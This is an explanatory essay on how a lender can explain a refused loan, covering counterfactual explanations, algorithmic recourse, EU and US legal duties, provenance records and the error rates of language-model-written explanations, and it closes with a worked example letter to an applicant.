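A refused applicant usually wants to know first what would have changed the decision. The toy lender approves a loan if 10A − 100B/A is at least 0, where A is the monthly income and B the monthly debt payment, both in thousands of euros. Multiplying by A and rearranging gives a simpler condition:

A² ≥ 10B

If the applicant's debt payment stays at 1,000 euros, she needs an income of about 3,162 euros. If her income stays at 2,000 euros, her debt payment has to fall to 400. She could also change both, for example to an income of 2,500 and a payment of 625.

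A program that changes only the income feature and leaves the debt ratio at 0.5 gives a different answer, 5,000 euros. But someone who earns 5,000 and has a ratio of 0.5 pays 2,500 on debts, two and a half times what the applicant pays. Her ratio would fall as her income rose, so the program overstates the income she needs by more than 1,800 euros.

Even at the correct figure of 3,162 euros, the score is −0.006, so the lender would still refuse. A letter should round the figure up to 3,170 euros.

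### The closest case with a different decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people about the closest case in which the decision would have been different. They wanted this to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. The method searches for new values x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

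λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new values, y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance from the person's current values x. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. The method calculates d by dividing the change in each value by that value's typical spread in the data and adding up the results.

Suppose the typical spread is 1 for income and 0.5 for debt payments. Raising the applicant's income to 3.162 has a distance of 1.16, and lowering her debt payment to 0.4 has a distance of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, so the method selects the higher income. If the spread of debt payments were 0.6, it would select the lower payment, at a distance of 1. The spread among other customers doesn't measure how easy each change is for her, so the lender should give her both options.

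A lender giving advice can leave out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, but an auditor still needs to see them because they can reveal discrimination.

### From a different case to an action

A counterfactual case describes circumstances in which a person would have received a different decision, but not how to reach them. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) instead defines recourse as a set of interventions. The method uses a structural causal model to predict how each intervention would affect the particular person, and searches for the set that leads to a favourable decision with the least effort.

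The lender knows the equation for the debt ratio, but the other equations describe the applicant's life. Suppose the only better-paid work she can find is in another town, and the payments on a car to get there would take up a fifth of her extra income. If her income rose to 3,162 euros, her debt payments would rise to 1,232 euros. Her score would be −7.4, and the lender would refuse her again. To be approved, she would need an income of about 3,646 euros.

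Karimi and others later proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. A lender rarely knows them, so it is safer to write "we would have approved an income of 3,170 euros with the same debt payments" than "find a better-paid job and we will approve you". The first statement describes the lender's own rule, which the lender can check.

An action can also change a score without changing the outcome the score predicts. Suppose the applicant borrows from her uncle to pay off part of her bank debt. Her recorded payment falls to 400 euros a month and the lender approves her, but she now owes her uncle 600 euros a month and is no better able to repay a new loan. If she had used savings to pay off the same debt, the score would have risen just as much, but her finances might have improved too. Similarly, injecting insulin before a glucose test could lower a patient's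 predicted probability of diabetes, but the patient would still have the disease.

The applicant may only care about getting the loan. But the lender shouldn't suggest that a better score means she can afford it.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

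In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court added that, for this kind of profiling, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to give her a counterfactual explanation, telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The word "actually" makes it hard to defend an explanation that describes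 an older version of the pipeline or a simpler stand-in for the model.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted the company to disclose much more, including the formula and a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own. The company objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. It also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would put trade secrets at risk.

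A person can check whether her data are correct by using the general right of access in Article 15, which includes a copy of the data. If the company didn't collect the data from her, Article 15(1)(g) also entitles her to any available information about their source. A provenance record helps the company meet this duty. After the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to make its members aware of the judgment.

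The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people adversely affected by a decision. According to Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), they can ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR provision, this right can apply when a loan officer uses a score to help make the decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 86*.

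It is less clear when Article 86 starts to matter in practice. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it keeps the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. This is the date artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave before the law changed in 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that it is unchanged. However, the new *Article 113*, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones three sections of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026).

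However, the postponed sections include most of Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. The opposing argument is that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 too and didn't. A cautious lender would act as if the duty already applied.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that a score was too low isn't enough. One reason on the regulator's sample form, "excessive obligations in relation to income", fits the toy lender's debt ratio. But the lender doesn't have to explain what would have changed the decision.

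The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these rules to complex algorithms and warned against relying on the sample form's list of reasons when it doesn't include the real one. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so lenders should check a circular's current status before citing it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on the circulars.

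| Law | Collected fields | Features and model | Training records | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | A copy of the data, and their source if known | How the process actually used the data | No express duty to the applicant | Human review and a chance to contest the result |
| AI Act Article 86 | Only as far as they are a main element of the decision | The system's role | No express duty to the applicant | The main elements |
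| US credit law | The credit agency's name, if the lender used its report | The principal reasons | No express duty to the applicant | Notice of the refusal |

### Turning a provenance record into sentences

*Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, distinguishes six types of explanation. These types need different evidence, and a provenance record can supply only some of it.

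| Type | What it covers | Evidence the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision | The model, the feature construction and reruns with changed inputs |
| Responsibility | Who built and manages the system, and who can review a decision | The people and organisations in the provenance record |
| Data | Which data the system used, and how | The sources and steps in the provenance record |
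| Fairness | What the lender did to avoid unfair treatment | Comparisons of results and errors between groups |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the system is | Error rates and tests under unusual conditions |
| Impact | What the system's use does to people | Evidence of what happens to them after the decision |

*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2021) describes a loan example developed with the ICO. The researchers adapted a simulated lender's decision pipeline to record provenance, classified the explanations that different audiences and regulations call for, and built a prototype that generates them from that record.

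The toy lender could do something similar with a query and a sentence with blanks. The query follows the derivation links from the applicant's ratio back to the debt file. A program then fills in the sentence "Your debt payment of … comes from …, which we received on …". If the record has no date, the program can leave out that part or alert an employee. It can't invent a date, but it will repeat any mistake in the record. It can only answer questions that someone has written a sentence for.

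In *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance*, Kalo and Guha (2025) propose a conversation instead. Their prototype chatbot explains a system that learns to describe a category from examples, such as actors who have won an Oscar. The chatbot adds the data sources and the extraction procedure to a language model's prompt, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. When asked how the category treats actors who won an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot answered that the record contained no information about this, which is better than a confident guess.

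Another of its answers called the information "verified from Wikipedia", although the record showed only where it came from. An applicant who reads that the lender has "verified" a debt might not check whether it is hers.

The evaluation used language models instead of people. They played six kinds of user, such as a curious citizen and someone sceptical about data, and another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. Kalo and Guha consider tests with real users impractical for so many kinds of user and task, though they acknowledge concerns about using language models as substitutes.

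### Language models as narrators

Language models can also turn feature scores into prose. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) measured how often this introduces errors. DeepSeek-V3 received SHAP scores for 100 predictions from five datasets and described the four most important features for each prediction. A language model then extracted each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compared them with the original scores. This check resembles the one in *How good is my story?* (2024).

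In the worst of four runs, 31 of the 100 texts contained at least one error. The researchers chose this run to leave room for improvement, so the usual rate was lower. Most errors were in the order of the features, but 17 of the 400 feature descriptions had the wrong direction and four had the wrong value. On a credit dataset, three of 20 texts had errors.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, sending the detected errors back for correction reduced the number of faulty texts from 30 to three. (It started at 30 because the extraction varied slightly between runs.) Asking another agent to make the text flow better undid most of this improvement, leaving 25 or 28 faulty texts, depending on the setup. This agent sometimes suggested changes that contradicted the scores, such as reversing a feature's effect to fit common sense.

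Common sense caused errors in the original texts too. In a model of exam results, the absence of family support raised one student's predicted chance of passing, but the language model described it as a disadvantage. This kind of error is dangerous because it can hide a model's faults. A narrator that made it with the pneumonia model would write that asthma raised a patient's predicted risk, and a doctor reading the text would never discover that the model had lowered it.

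The check also misses reasons that the narrator makes up. For a model that predicts whether a football team will have the man of the match, the narrator wrote that 22 fouls hurt the team's chances, "likely reflecting a lack of discipline", though the scores contain nothing about discipline. "How good is my story?" explored assessing such additions with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. When He and Martens tried this, they found the results uninformative.

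A text can also report the scores accurately and still mislead its reader. An accurate description of the toy lender's feature scores would mislead by giving the debt ratio, rather than income, as the main reason for the refusal.

Adapting texts to their readers brings further problems. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to plan, write and review separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists about predictions of diabetes and stroke. Another language model then extracted from the texts whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Nearly all of these directions matched the scores in the texts for clinicians and data scientists, but only 70% did in the texts for patients. A single prompt asking for a text for patients reached 99%, so simple language doesn't explain the gap.

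Three language-model judges still ranked the new system's patient texts above those of every other system tested, so their rankings are poor evidence that a text is faithful to the scores.

The patient texts also moved features that people can change, such as body mass index, further up the list. Patients could take this order as medical advice, which feature scores can't support.

### What tests with people have covered

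Musicco and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, five in each of the three groups. Clinicians gave the texts an average of 4.7 out of 5 for understandability and 4.1 for trust. Lay readers, who played the part of patients, gave averages of 4.2 for understandability, 3.5 for usefulness and 3.0 for trust. The researchers call the survey preliminary. They didn't compare the texts with other explanations or test what participants had understood. The lower trust isn't necessarily a bad result, given how many directions were wrong in the patient texts.

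*How good is my story?* mentions a pilot study in which participants preferred narratives to plots of SHAP scores. That preference is plausible, but readers without the original scores would struggle to notice the errors He and Martens found. None of these tests checked whether people could find a mistake in their own data or choose an action that would change the decision.

### A complete explanation for the refused applicant

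The left column below is a letter the toy lender could send, with invented names and dates. The right column shows the evidence the lender should keep on file for each part. In this version, the lender can't rule out that the debt belongs to another customer with the same name.

| What the applicant reads | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| We refused your loan application on 5 October 2026. A computer program made this decision, and no employee reviewed it. | The decision log |
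| We used a monthly income of €2,000, from the payslip you sent us on 1 October, and monthly debt payments of €1,000, from a file we received from Northern Credit Agency on 2 October. | The provenance record, which shows the sources but not whether they are correct |
| We matched the agency's file to you by name only. Please check that these debts are yours. If they aren't, and you have no other debts, we would have approved your application. | The join recorded in the provenance; a rerun with a debt payment of 0, which gives a score of 20 |
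| The program looks at your income and at how much of it goes to debt payments. A higher income helps, and a larger share going to debt counts against you. Your share is 50%. | The code that computes the ratio, and the weights in the model |
| With the same income, we would have approved debt payments of €400 or less. With the same debt payments, we would have approved an income of €3,170 or more. Changing both can also work, for example an income of €2,500 with debt payments of €620. | Reruns of the saved pipeline with the ratio recomputed; the program still refuses a payment of €410 or an income of €3,160 |
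| These figures describe our rules on 5 October, and the rules may change. Meeting them would not necessarily mean that you could afford the loan. | The saved version of the pipeline; the lender has no evidence about how such changes would affect repayment |
| The program learned its rules from past customers' repayments. We have not tested how particular past loans affected your result. | The training log; nobody retrained the model without those loans |
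| To correct a figure, give us your view or ask for a review, call Eva Brandt in credit review on the number above. She can change the decision. You can also complain to the data protection authority. | The lender's record of who has this authority; the applicant's rights under the GDPR |

The letter gives the data before the reasons because a wrong debt payment would make the rest of the letter irrelevant. The applicant knows what to check because the letter includes the words "by name only"; a vague phrase such as "external credit data" would have hidden the weak match.

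A program can fill in the figures, dates and names from the provenance record and the reruns. A language model could translate the letter or simplify its wording, as long as the lender compares every figure and direction with the original.

Before using the letter, the lender could test it on people who know nothing about the model. It could ask them which figure they would check first, whether the program would approve an application with debt payments of €300 and the same income, and who can change the decision. It should also ask whether an approval would mean they could afford the loan. A reader who answers yes has misunderstood the letter, even if she rates it 5 out of 5 for clarity.
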